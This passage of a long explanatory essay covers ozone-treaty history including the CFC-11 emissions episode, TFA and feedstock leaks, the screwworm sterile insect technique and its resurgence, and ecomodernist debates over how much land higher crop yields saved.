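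In 2025 German authorities proposed that the European Union classify TFA as likely to harm unborn children, because rabbits given large doses had young with malformed eyes. Producers of fluorinated gases reply that those doses were millions of times what people take in from rain, and that the body excretes TFA quickly. The treaty's panel on environmental effects has also judged the risk from refrigerants minimal for the rest of this century. Critics such as Arp and colleagues, who in 2024 called TFA's accumulation a global threat, are more worried about the trend, because concentrations are rising, plants take TFA up from the soil, and waterworks cannot remove it with ordinary filters.

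Defenders of the refrigerants have also argued that most TFA must be natural, because the sea holds far more of it than industry has ever made. In 2021 Joudan, De Silva and Young reviewed the evidence for a natural source and found it insufficient. Even if the sea did hold a large natural amount, we could infer little from it about lakes and wells, where the newer TFA collects.

On present evidence, TFA from refrigerants is probably not harming people, but there is little evidence on the effects of low doses over a lifetime. A mistake would also be hard to undo. If manufacturers stopped using HFO-1234yf and the last of it leaked out, the gas would stop producing TFA within weeks, but the TFA already in lakes and groundwater would stay.

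### The CFC-11 that came back

Rich countries stopped making CFCs for general use in 1996 and poorer ones in 2010. Governments report their own production, but scientists can check the total from the air, because

yearly emissions = change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ lifetime).

The atmosphere held about 5.5 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the early 2010s. CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 52 years, so natural processes would have destroyed about 106,000 tonnes of it each year. If the total fell by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions that year must have been about 56,000 tonnes. Scientists expected some emissions because old foam and refrigerators still contained CFC-11, but those emissions should have declined as the old stock ran down.

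In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed sharply after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although reported production was close to zero. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then questioned foam makers in China, several of whom admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used data from downwind monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China.

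Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and closed illegal plants. World emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, more than the original rise. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the tenth report by the treaty's scientific panel, confirms that emissions fell substantially. It adds that scientists cannot tell whether all of the unexpected emissions have stopped, because there are too few monitoring stations and leaks from old products are hard to estimate.

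The treaty's members found and largely ended the problem within a few years, with little lasting damage to the ozone layer. But the episode shows that the CFC ban depends more on enforcement than the ban on leaded petrol does. A foam maker who goes back to CFC-11 saves money and still gets good foam, whereas a refiner who went back to lead would ruin customers' catalytic converters. It was also partly luck that there were stations close enough to locate the source, since much of the world has none nearby.

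### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have phased out 99.5% of controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) updates that work. Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

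The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. In 2025 the hole averaged 18.7 million square kilometres in its peak season and was the fifth smallest since 1992, as WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports. A year later it averaged about 25 million square kilometres over the same dates, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to Rediff's *Ozone Layer Healing* (2026). The hole was larger because of the weather in 2026, when an unusually strong polar vortex kept cold air trapped for longer. Chlorine in the air falls by only about half a per cent a year, so it cannot explain such a large change.

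The better sign of recovery is the amount of chlorine and bromine over Antarctica, which WMO says has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. NASA's Paul Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if chlorine had still been at its 2000 level, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

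NOAA reports that ozone in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions has shown no sign of recovery, although models predicted a small one. In the late 2010s, chlorine from short-lived industrial gases, which the treaty doesn't cover, rose by about 2 parts per trillion a year. Chlorine from controlled gases fell by about 15 parts per trillion a year, so the uncontrolled gases offset about a seventh of the decline.

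### Leaks from chemical plants

The largest known delay to recovery comes from an exemption. The treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, which are raw materials for making other chemicals, often fluorinated ones. Negotiators had assumed that only 0.5% of the feedstock would escape and that its use would shrink. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that about 3.6% escapes. Use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery*. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if 0.5% leaked and use had stayed at its 2000 level.

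Reimann and colleagues projected three scenarios. If leaks continue at the present rate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes recovers in 2073. If factories cut leaks to 0.5%, it recovers in 2066, and with no leaks at all, in 2065. The present rate therefore delays recovery by an estimated seven years, with a range of six to eleven, compared with 0.5%. These dates are later than 2040 because they track the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. Ozone itself should return sooner, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Cutting leaks to 0.5% achieves nearly all of the benefit, so factories would not have to stop every leak. In November 2025, however, governments failed to agree on any action about feedstocks, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

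A related problem is HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. Its warming potential is 14,800, higher than that of CFC-12. Producers can burn it instead of venting it, and the Kigali Amendment requires them to destroy it as far as practicable. The 2022 assessment nevertheless put emissions at up to eight times the level expected from industry's reports. HCFC-22 is being phased out as a refrigerant, but chemical firms still make large amounts of it as a feedstock for plastics such as Teflon.

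Some of the HFC-23 may form in the air from HFOs, a possibility the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel has examined. EFCTC, a trade body for European fluorocarbon makers, argues that HFOs produced less than 17 tonnes of it in 2022. Producers have an interest in a low figure, but even ten times that amount would be a small part of total emissions, which exceed 10,000 tonnes a year. Unreported venting more likely explains most of the gap.

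The treaty's members discussed these problems in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they asked for more analysis of HFC-23 and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily. They could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations, or on stronger licensing and measures against illegal trade, all of which would help to catch another case like CFC-11.

They did agree to give the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new and the rest is unspent from earlier years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the previous three-year budget was a record $965 million. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that poorer countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, so the fund will cover roughly half of that. allAfrica's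 *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* also gives the panel's estimates for later years, which are $1.1 to $1.3 billion for 2030–2032 and $600 to $700 million for 2033–2035. If these estimates are right, the effort needed will soon start to fall, although the shortfall may push some of the work into later years.

### The world without the treaty

Scientists have modelled what would have happened if countries had kept using CFCs. Newman and colleagues (2009) assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances kept growing by 3% a year. In their simulation, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By then, the midday summer sun in cities such as Washington would have burned fair skin in about five minutes.

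CFCs are also greenhouse gases, so the treaty slowed global warming as a side effect. Velders and colleagues (2007) estimated that by 2010 it was preventing emissions equivalent to about 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. NOAA estimates that it will have avoided 0.5–1°C of warming by the middle of this century. Young and colleagues (2021) also counted the damage that ultraviolet light would have done to plants without the treaty, which would have made them absorb less carbon. They estimated 2.5°C of extra warming by 2100, about a third of it from the damage to plants.

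These comparisons probably overstate the treaty's benefit. Growth of 3% a year from 1988 to 2065 would make emissions almost ten times as large, and NOAA calls a similar scenario "extreme". CFCs had already lost much of their spray-can market before 1987. Governments would surely have acted even without a treaty as the ozone hole spread and people noticed sunburn and failing crops. A fairer comparison is with a slower, patchier set of national bans. Nobody knows how those would have gone, but even if emissions had only stayed level at their 1980s peak, chlorine would have kept building up for decades because CFCs last so long. The treaty's benefit is therefore certainly large, although the most dramatic estimates depend on assuming decades of inaction.

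### Bounded success or regrettable substitution?

There is a case for calling this a bounded success. Ozone depletion, the original harm, is shrinking, and there is an estimated date by which it should be nearly over. The main refrigerants now used in rich countries contain no chlorine, so using them for another century would not bring the ozone hole back. The panel's cost estimates suggest that the fund's work will decline from the 2030s. Each generation of substitutes has done much less damage to ozone and the climate than CFCs would have done.

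However, for most of its existence the treaty has also had to deal with problems caused by its own solutions. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026), a paper for the Kigali meeting, the technical panel's first estimate of the fund's needs for 2027–2029 was $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion. About nine-tenths of that was for getting rid of HCFCs and HFCs, the two families of chemicals that replaced CFCs. The last scheduled cut in HFCs is in 2047, sixty years after the treaty. Making newer fluorinated chemicals also causes some of the feedstock leaks that now delay the ozone layer's recovery. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that a group of civil society organisations at the Kigali meeting listed PFAS pollution from refrigerants among the treaty's emerging threats.

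Whether the substitution was regrettable depends on what HFCs are compared with. They were far better than CFCs. HFC emissions in 2020 were equivalent to 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about a seventh of what Velders and colleagues estimated the treaty was preventing each year by 2010. Like the hypothetical replacement in the first section, which caused 30 units of harm instead of 100, HFCs reduced the harm to the climate without ending it. They reduced the harm to the ozone layer even more.

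But HFCs were often worse than substances that contain no fluorine. Electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water, or to solder in a way that left nothing to clean. Makers of spray cans turned to hydrocarbons such as butane. Such alternatives, when they worked, avoided the chain of substitutes, which went on for decades where chemical companies supplied new fluorinated gases that fitted existing equipment. The companies had a commercial reason to prefer that route, and so did their customers, since it spared them a redesign.

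The ozone case is therefore heading for a bounded success. Governments will need to watch for illegal production as long as anyone can save money by going back to CFCs. World production of HFCs has only just started to fall, and the warming they cause will take longer to fall because the gases stay in the air for years. Further cuts depend on promises that run for another twenty years. TFA could still change the verdict. If it proves harmless at the levels people will encounter, the chain of substitutes will have ended with a minor nuisance, but otherwise the fourth generation will have caused a harm that no later substitute can remove.

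For some products, the chain of substitutes has already ended. Most new household refrigerators in Europe run on isobutane, which forms no TFA and has almost no effect on the climate. Like ammonia and methyl chloride, it burns, but it is hardly poisonous, and a modern refrigerator needs only about as much as a small can of cigarette lighter refill. HFCs are harder to replace in other uses. The Ozone Secretariat reports that makers of asthma inhalers must show that any new propellant is safe to breathe, and that some aircraft fire extinguishers still have no fully workable alternative to HFCs.

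## The screwworm: a success that needed permanent upkeep

Governments could stop vaccinating against smallpox because the virus no longer spread anywhere. They cleared the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living animals, from North and Central America, but it survived in South America and on some Caribbean islands. To keep it from returning, workers in Panama have had to breed and release millions of sterile flies every week. In 2023 the screwworm spread north past Panama, and by June 2026 it was back in Texas.

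A female screwworm fly lays up to 450 eggs at the edge of a wound, which can be as small as a tick bite. The maggots hatch within a day and burrow into the flesh, and the growing wound attracts more females. The maggots from one batch of eggs can kill a small animal, and repeated infestations can kill a grown cow, according to *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns* (Mastrangelo and Welch, 2012). To protect a herd, ranchers had to check every animal for wounds at least twice a week, which was hardly practical on a large ranch.

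### Knipling's idea

In 1937 Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), noticed that female screwworms usually mate only once, while males mate as often as they can. A female whose only mate was sterile would have no offspring. He therefore proposed breeding vast numbers of flies, sterilising them and releasing them among the wild ones. This became known as the sterile insect technique.

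His colleague Bushland had already learned to rear the maggots on ground meat, but they had no way to sterilise the flies until 1950, when Bushland and Hopkins tried an X-ray machine at an army hospital in Texas. Radiation breaks the chromosomes in the sperm. The sperm can still fertilise an egg, but the embryo soon dies. Van der Vloedt and Klassen, in *The development and application of the sterile insect technique*, describe a cage test with nine sterile males for every fertile one. Only 10% of the females laid fertile eggs, as Knipling's model predicted.

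Bull and Gomulkiewicz (2022), in *The sterile insect technique is protected from evolution of mate discrimination*, give a simple version of the model. Suppose there are *M* wild males, *M* wild females and *S* sterile males. If females mate at random, the chance that a female's mate is fertile is

*P* = *M*/(*M* + *S*).

If each female with a fertile mate leaves *b* daughters and *b* sons that survive to breed, the next generation contains *bPM* flies of each sex.

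The table assumes that *b* is 5, that the wild population starts with a million females, and that officials release 9 million sterile males each generation. The last column shows what would happen if they instead used an insecticide that killed 90% of the flies in each generation before they could breed.

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males per wild male | Females with a fertile mate | Wild females with insecticide instead |
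|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 9 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 18 | 5.3% | 500,000 |
| 2 | 131,579 | 68 | 1.4% | 250,000 |
| 3 | 9,480 | 949 | 0.1% | 125,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 180,000 | 0.0006% | 62,500 |
| 5 | 0 | – | – | 31,250 |

Both methods halve the population at first. The insecticide keeps halving it and takes 20 generations to bring it below one female. The sterile males take only five, because a constant 9 million compete with fewer wild males each generation.

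The population shrinks only if *S* is greater than (*b* − 1)*M*, which here means more than 4 million sterile males. With 3 million, a quarter of the females would find fertile mates, so the population would grow by 25% in the first generation. It would grow by 47% in the second, because the same number of sterile males would be competing with more fertile ones.

Real programmes need far more flies than the model suggests, because factory-reared flies compete less well and often land in the wrong places. In *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America*, Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias (2019) compared actual releases with the number needed in a simulation with perfect sterile flies. They very roughly estimated that the real flies were 1.7% as effective as the perfect ones. At that rate, officials would need to release about 530 million males to match 9 million perfect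 ones.

### From Curaçao to Panama

USDA scientists first tried the method in the field on Sanibel Island, a few kilometres off Florida. Most of the eggs they collected there were sterile, but the fly persisted because females that had already mated kept arriving from the mainland, and sterile males could not stop them from laying fertile eggs.

The scientists then chose Curaçao, a Dutch island about 65 km from Venezuela, and began releasing flies there in August 1954. Releasing about 78 a week per square kilometre had little effect, but releasing roughly twice as many eradicated the screwworm. Van der Vloedt and Klassen say this took seven weeks, while Mastrangelo and Welch say 14. Curaçao stayed free of the fly until December 1975, when a shipment of livestock probably brought it back. A second campaign removed it in 1977.

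The campaign in the south-eastern United States, from 1957 to 1959, cost $10 million, about half what the fly had been costing livestock owners there each year. Work in the south-west began in 1962, and officials declared the whole country free of the fly in 1966. This was premature, since the country reported 95,600 cases in 1972 and had its last native case in 1982.

A barrier against the fly at the border with Mexico had to be 2,400 km long, so the campaign moved south to where the land is narrower. A barrier across southern Mexico would have needed 150 million sterile flies a week, but one in eastern Panama needed only about 40 million. Mexico was officially free of the fly in 1991, and Panama in 2006. Gutierrez and colleagues put the cost of eradication at more than $750 million. Mastrangelo and Welch estimate that it saved livestock producers over $1 billion a year.

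The weather helped eradicate the screwworm. Readshaw, a critic of the programme, called the eradication a "grand delusion" and argued that cold weather in the late 1970s had suppressed the fly. Gutierrez and colleagues agree that the cold was important. In their analysis, cold and rainfall in the previous year predicted the number of American cases, whereas the number of sterile flies released had no significant effect. But officials used case reports to decide where to send sterile flies, which could hide the benefit of releasing them. The screwworm also stayed away after 1982, even though the weather in several later years was ideal for outbreaks, and cold cannot explain its disappearance from tropical Mexico and Central America.

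By 2012, workers were releasing 25 to 50 million sterile males a week over 30,000 square kilometres near Panama's border with Colombia. Breeding and releasing a thousand flies cost about $1.40, so 50 million a week would have cost $3.6 million a year. Mastrangelo and Welch also give a cost of $182 per square kilometre, which comes to $5.5 million a year for the whole zone. Inspecting animals may have cost extra, but both figures are well under 1% of the yearly savings.

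### The return north

Panama declared an emergency in July 2023 after cases in livestock surged. *Of cattle and humans*, a medical review, reports that the outbreak reached Costa Rica, Nicaragua, Honduras and Guatemala in the following year. Mexico confirmed its first case in November 2024, and by June 2026 the fly had infested more than 30,000 animals there, according to a Reuters report in The Spokesman-Review, *U.S., Mexico inaugurate sterile fly plant in Chiapas in cross-border screwworm fight*.

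The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization blames increased animal movement, illegal livestock trade, environmental pressures, and gaps in surveillance and response, as KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reports. How much each contributed is unclear, but the speed of the spread suggests that moving infested livestock was important. A generation takes at least 20 days, so there was time for about 24 generations between Panama's emergency and Mexico's first case. In warm, humid country females usually travel about 3 km, and sometimes 10 to 20 km. Even at 20 km per generation, the flies would have advanced only about 480 km, and Mexico is roughly 1,500 km from Panama City. (Winds can carry them much further in dry country.)

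A shortage of sterile flies is less likely to explain how the screwworm got through the barrier, because the plant in Panama could make about 100 million a week, at least twice what the barrier had been using. But the shortage helps explain why governments could not stop the outbreak once it spread. During the original campaign, each of the seven Central American countries, including Panama, needed between 24 and 120 million flies a week, or about 540 million in total. Officials had cleared those countries largely in sequence, but now several were infested at once. Mexico's old plant, which could make 500 million a week, had closed in 2012, mainly to save money.

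Governments were also slow to respond. The joint US–Panamanian commission that runs the barrier began warning in 2023 that the fly was moving north, but neither Mexico nor the United States announced plans for a new plant until 2025.

The United States has kept its border mostly closed to live Mexican cattle since May 2025, stopping a trade of more than a million animals a year, but the fly still crossed. Detections fell sharply in August and September 2026, according to KEDT's *New World screwworm cases surge to 79* (2026), but rose from 36 in October to 104 in November. By 29 November, USDA had confirmed 191 infestations in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 97 of them still active. All three states had restrictions on moving livestock by 2 December, according to Scott's *More New World screwworm cases are detected* (2026).

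The American outbreak is still far smaller than the one in 1972, but the timing is worrying. In 1972 cases peaked in August and fell as the weather cooled, whereas in 2026 they nearly tripled between October and November.

### The new fly plants

On 27 June 2026 Mexico and the United States opened a plant at Metapa, near the Guatemalan border, in a converted fruit-fly facility. It will start by producing 30 million flies a week and eventually produce 60 to 100 million, according to Holbrooks (2026) in *TSCRA commends USDA on Mexico sterile fly facility*. USDA contributed $21 million, and Reuters puts the total cost at over $50 million. But the US ambassador said the United States would invest $83.8 million, according to TAG24's *US and Mexico open sterile fly production plant*.

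A much larger plant, costing $750 million, is under construction at Moore Air Base in Texas. It should produce 100 million flies a week at first and 300 million later, according to Tulsa Today's *New Texas Sterile Fly Facility* (2026). USDA has moved the plant's opening from November 2027 to spring 2027, as Douglas (2026) reported in *US farm agency says Texas sterile fly facility to open*.

Together with Panama's, these plants should eventually make about 500 million flies a week, roughly what Mexico's old plant could make by itself. The Texas plant alone will cost $750 million, about as much as the entire original eradication before adjusting for inflation. At 2012 prices, that would have paid for the sterile flies released over the Panama barrier for more than a century.

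### Why the upkeep could not end

For years, a modest and fairly steady effort kept the harm from screwworms close to zero north of the barrier. The harm returned when that effort was no longer enough, though it isn't clear that officials had been doing less than before. If smugglers were moving more cattle, the old routine may have become inadequate even though officials carried it out faithfully. In that case, the cattle trade had increased the effort needed, not adaptation by the fly.

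Success also made people more dependent on the barrier. Governments closed spare plants, and ranchers no longer had to inspect every animal twice a week. The number of cattle in Texas grew from 6.5 million in 1974 to 12.3 million in 2016, and Gutierrez and colleagues attribute part of that growth to eradication. Ellul's point about dependence applies here too, because the region now has more to lose if the releases fail.

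But the technique does not always need permanent upkeep. In 1988 the screwworm appeared in Libya, probably in livestock shipped from South America, and by 1990 it had spread over 26,500 square kilometres. A campaign of inspections and sterile fly releases began that December, using flies from Mexico. Cool weather helped, and the last confirmed case was in April 1991. Unlike Panama, Libya needed no permanent barrier, because no neighbouring country had screwworms that could reinvade.

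To end the upkeep in Panama, governments would have to remove the fly from South America. At $182 per square kilometre, treating half the continent at once would cost about $1.6 billion a year. That might be worth paying, since Brazil alone loses an estimated $1.7 billion a year to the fly. But success is far from certain. A campaign in Jamaica that began in 1996 failed, even though Jamaica is an island.

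### Did females come to avoid sterile males?

The campaign would look more like escalation if wild females evolved to reject sterile males, much as bacteria evolve resistance to drugs. After the large outbreak of 1972, some researchers suspected that factory males competed poorly for mates, or that some wild flies belonged to separate populations that would not mate with factory flies. Lachance and colleagues later found no genetic barrier to mating.

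Male flies bred in a factory for many generations adapt to life there and become worse at mating in the wild. Bull and Gomulkiewicz report that this weakened the programme in the 1970s, and that new breeding stock from the wild restored it. Van der Vloedt and Klassen say that managers must replace the strain about every 18 months. Replacing it is routine maintenance, since the same solution works each time.

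The way officials released the flies may also have been at fault. *Responses of the Screwworm, Cochliomyia Hominivorax, to Two Sterile Male Release Methods* describes a 1976 trial in south Texas in which aircraft dropped smaller batches along flight lines 2 km apart, instead of the usual 8 km. More females mated with sterile males, even though the aircraft released fewer flies per square kilometre. But the density of wild egg masses was no lower, so the trial did not show that closer spacing reduced the population.

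A simple calculation also suggests that avoidance would evolve too slowly to save the population. Suppose that 1,000 of the million females in the earlier example are four times as likely to choose a given fertile male as a given sterile one, and that their daughters inherit this preference. Their number first grows to about 1,540. But they still need fertile males, which are disappearing because most females lack the preference. Their numbers then fall to 1,400, 390 and 9, and they die out with the rest in the fifth generation. Before they die out, their share of the population rises from 0.1% to about 14%, but by that point hardly any flies are left.

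In Bull and Gomulkiewicz's models, avoidance of sterile males can defeat a release program if it is common at the start, if officials repeatedly stop too early, or if they cut releases in proportion to the wild population as it falls. *Release of genetically engineered insects* reports that wild flies of another species, the melon fly, evolved to reject sterile males in Japan, but officials still eradicated them by changing the number they released.

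Screwworms have evolved resistance to insecticides. One Jamaican strain was 78 times as resistant as normal to coumaphos, which ranchers use on wounds. Screwworms have not evolved comparable resistance to sterile males in more than sixty years of use, and the Food and Agriculture Organization does not list females avoiding sterile males among the causes of the present outbreak. USDA researchers are still improving the flies and have developed a male-only strain called NovoFly, described in Oklahoma Farm Report's *USDA Researchers Advance Sterile Insect Technique with Male-Only "NovoFly" Strain*. Sterilizing females takes about twice as much radiation as sterilizing males, so a plant that raises only males can use a lower dose, which leaves them healthier and better at competing for mates.

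## The ecomodernist defence and the case of higher farm yields

Keeping the screwworm out of North America took constant work, but for years that work cost far less than the fly's damage had. Ecomodernists think many technological fixes are worth having for the same reason, even if they need upkeep and cause new problems. They believe intensive technology can raise living standards while shrinking human demands on nature. Their main example is the rise in crop yields since 1960, which let farmers feed more than twice as many people on about a quarter more cropland.

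Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters?* compares the idea to Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice, in which magic causes a disaster and more skilful use of the same magic ends it. Ellul would have agreed that modern societies behave like this, but he denied that it leaves them with less trouble.

### The manifesto's argument

In 2015 eighteen scholars and campaigners set out the view in the Breakthrough Institute's *An Ecomodernist Manifesto*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

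1. People do most damage to nature where they depend on it directly, by cutting forests for fuel, hunting wild animals for meat or clearing land for low-yield farms.
2. High-yield farming, dense cities and nuclear power meet the same needs with less land and fewer wild resources, so human welfare can rise while the damage falls.
3. These methods have side effects, but better technology can reduce them.
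4. Going back to older methods would be worse, because they do more damage per person and could not support today's population.
5. Societies should therefore adopt intensive methods faster, and deal with the side effects as they go.

The second step depends on what the signatories call decoupling, which is relative when environmental damage grows more slowly than the economy and absolute when total damage falls while the economy grows. If the economy grows by 3% a year and damage per unit of output falls by 2%, total damage still rises by about 1% a year, because 1.03 × 0.98 is roughly 1.01. Total damage falls only when damage per unit falls by more than 2.9% a year.

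"An Ecomodernist Manifesto" reports that the land needed to feed an average person halved in the fifty years from the mid-1960s. It also reports that rich countries use less nitrogen for each unit of production, but acknowledges that total nitrogen pollution is still rising. Its signatories think total human impact on the environment could peak and decline this century.

For the fourth step, ecomodernists argue that one or two million people were enough to hunt most of North America's large mammals to extinction, and that up to three-quarters of all deforestation happened before the Industrial Revolution. This is a good reason not to return to hunting or medieval farming, but few critics propose that. It has little bearing on whether to give up one particular technology. For example, refiners stopped adding lead to petrol without people having to give up cars.

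### Latour on looking after technologies

The French sociologist Bruno Latour gave ecomodernists a different argument. In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein flees in horror from his creature, which turns violent only after he abandons it. Latour (2012), in *Love Your Monsters*, argued that abandoning the creature was Frankenstein's real crime. He thought people should keep caring for their technologies as parents care for their children, and should expect unintended consequences as a normal part of any action. He read the precautionary principle, which others treat as a ban on anything not yet proven safe, as a duty to follow up whatever an action leads to.

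Latour therefore accepted much of Ellul's description, including that technology ties people to more and more things that need their attention, but he did not regard this as a loss. At best, his advice leads to fixes that keep working as long as people maintain them. The governments that closed their spare screwworm plants would have done well to follow it.

The people who look after a technology also need to be willing to withdraw it. Hamilton's *Love Your Scapegoats* retells the story of Frankenstein, making him a nervous assistant who runs away, while his professor, the monster's true creator, stays and glories in it. The history of leaded petrol fits this version better, because its makers never abandoned it and defended it for decades.

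Latour turned against the manifesto almost as soon as it appeared. In June 2015 he told a Breakthrough Institute conference that ecomodernism reminded him of an electronic cigarette, a "great technical fix" that lets addicts carry on as before. He made two main complaints in the talk, published as Latour (2015), *Fifty Shades of Green*. He argued that "decoupling" revived the old dream of escaping from nature at a time when the climate was reacting quickly to what people did. He also argued that the manifesto contained no politics, because it did not identify its supporters' opponents.

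The cigarette comparison is a weaker criticism than he intended, because British health officials consider vaping far less harmful than smoking. A smoker who switches is still addicted but much better off. His complaint about politics is stronger. The signatories ask for public research money, regulation and a wilderness movement, but they say little about who would oppose their plans. Getting rid of lead and CFCs required defeating or winning over particular companies.

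### Pinker and Danaher on optimism

The psychologist Steven Pinker defends a more optimistic view in the Breakthrough Institute's *Enlightenment Environmentalism*, which he adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argues from physics that any use of energy creates some waste, so the right amount of pollution is not zero. He then argues that the harms of industry have to be weighed against its great benefits to people, and that technology can provide those benefits with less harm. Since 1970, for example, Americans have cut their emissions of five air pollutants by almost two-thirds while driving twice as many miles. Pinker gives environmental laws much of the credit.

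Writing about food, Pinker concedes that "no single method of growing it has ever been sustainable", which supports Ellul's view. He borrows a three-part cycle from the geographer Ruth DeFries, in which people find a way to grow more food and their numbers rise, the method then falls short or causes trouble, and they move to another. Farmers have gone from crop rotation to guano to chemical fertiliser in this way. This cycle is a treadmill, and Pinker's case depends on people always finding the next method in time. They failed to in Ireland, where about a million people died after blight destroyed the potato crop in the 1840s.

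Pinker calls his optimism conditional, meaning people can solve these problems if they do the work. The Breakthrough Institute's friendly reply, *It's the Technology, Stupid*, objects that his climate plan needed half a dozen technologies that did not yet exist, and recommends having a Plan B.

The philosopher John Danaher reached a similar position in *Techno-optimism* (2022). He defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key part in making good prevail over bad. He concludes that strong versions are indefensible because nobody can show that good will prevail. A modest version, in which people have some power to make good prevail by acting together, may be defensible. An ecomodernist could justify a fix on the weaker claim that the world will probably be better with it than without it, provided there is no serious risk of irreversible disaster.

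### How much land did higher yields save?

Between 1961 and 2005, world crop production rose by 162% and cropland by only 27%, according to *Greenhouse gas mitigation by agricultural intensification* (Burney, Davis and Lobell, 2010). Output per hectare roughly doubled, thanks to new varieties, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. To find out how much land this had saved, Burney, Davis and Lobell calculated how much farmers would have needed if yields and fertiliser per hectare had stayed at their 1961 levels. They used two scenarios, one in which farmers grow as much as they really did and another in which they grow only enough to keep output per person at its 1961 level.

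The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding varieties, mainly of wheat and rice, through poorer countries from the 1960s. In *Green Revolution research saved an estimated 18 to 27 million hectares*, Stevenson, Villoria and colleagues (2013) simulated the year 2004 as if the varieties of the main staple crops had not improved since 1965. They used a model of the world economy, linked to a map of land use, in which prices change and people respond.

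| Study | What the scenario leaves out | Extra cropland needed, million hectares | Extra emissions, billion tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burney and colleagues, actual output | All yield gains since 1961 | 1,514 | 161 |
| Burney and colleagues, 1961 output per person | All yield gains since 1961 | 864 | 86.5 |
| Stevenson and colleagues | Better staple varieties since 1965 | 17.9 to 26.7 | Not estimated |

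The top figure for land is larger than all the cropland in use in 2005, and 161 billion tonnes is about a third of the carbon that people emitted between 1850 and 2005. Nearly all of the 161 billion tonnes comes from clearing land. Burney and colleagues assume that each hectare cleared loses about 105 tonnes of carbon, which comes to 159 billion tonnes for 1,514 million hectares. Any error in the estimate of land therefore carries over to the estimate of emissions.

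The lowest and highest estimates of land spared differ by a factor of more than 80, partly because Stevenson and colleagues removed only plant breeding and left fertiliser and irrigation in place. Burney and colleagues attribute about a third of the growth in farm productivity to research. But a third of their lower estimate is still about 290 million hectares, more than ten times what Stevenson and colleagues found.

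Most of the remaining gap probably comes from prices. If yields had stayed low, food would have cost more, so people would have bought less and farmers would have worked harder to get more from their existing fields. Burney and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios ignore these effects. They cite earlier modelling in which, without the Green Revolution, food prices would have been 35–66% higher but the crop area only 2.8–4.9% larger.

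The small estimates, 17.9 to 26.7 million hectares, are therefore a better guide to how much land farmers would have cleared than the large ones, which show how much land the world's food would have required at 1961 yields. At 105 tonnes of carbon per hectare, clearing the smaller estimates' range would affect about 2 to 3 billion tonnes. That may be too high, because in the simulation the new fields mostly replaced pasture, and only about 2 million hectares of forest disappeared.

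*Adoption of improved crop varieties limited biodiversity losses, terrestrial carbon emissions* (2025) also finds that better varieties slowed the growth of cropland between 1961 and 2015. They raised world crop output by 226 million tonnes and lowered prices by 1.7%, so some of the gain went into extra food. Stevenson and colleagues thought that, without improved varieties, the hunger and poverty caused by higher prices would have mattered far more than the lost land.

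### When higher yields expand farmland

In *Techno-Fix* (2011), a thorough attack on technological optimism, Michael and Joyce Huesemann argue that efficiency gains tend to be self-defeating. A more efficient process makes its product cheaper, so people use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect.

Whether rebound cancels the saving depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose that doubling the yield *Y* halves the price of a crop. Let *ε* be the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. The amount sold is then proportional to *Y*^*ε*. The land needed is the amount sold divided by the yield, so

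land is proportional to *Y*^(*ε* − 1).

If *ε* is 0.3, doubling the yield reduces the land needed by 38%. If *ε* is 1, it makes no difference, and if *ε* is 1.5, farmers use 41% more land. People eat only a limited amount of bread and rice, so for staple foods in the world as a whole *ε* is well below 1, and the Huesemanns' argument fails. The argument is much stronger for a single exporting region. Farmers there can sell far more without lowering the world price much, so each improvement makes it profitable to plough more land, sometimes by clearing forest, even when the same improvement reduces the land farmed worldwide.

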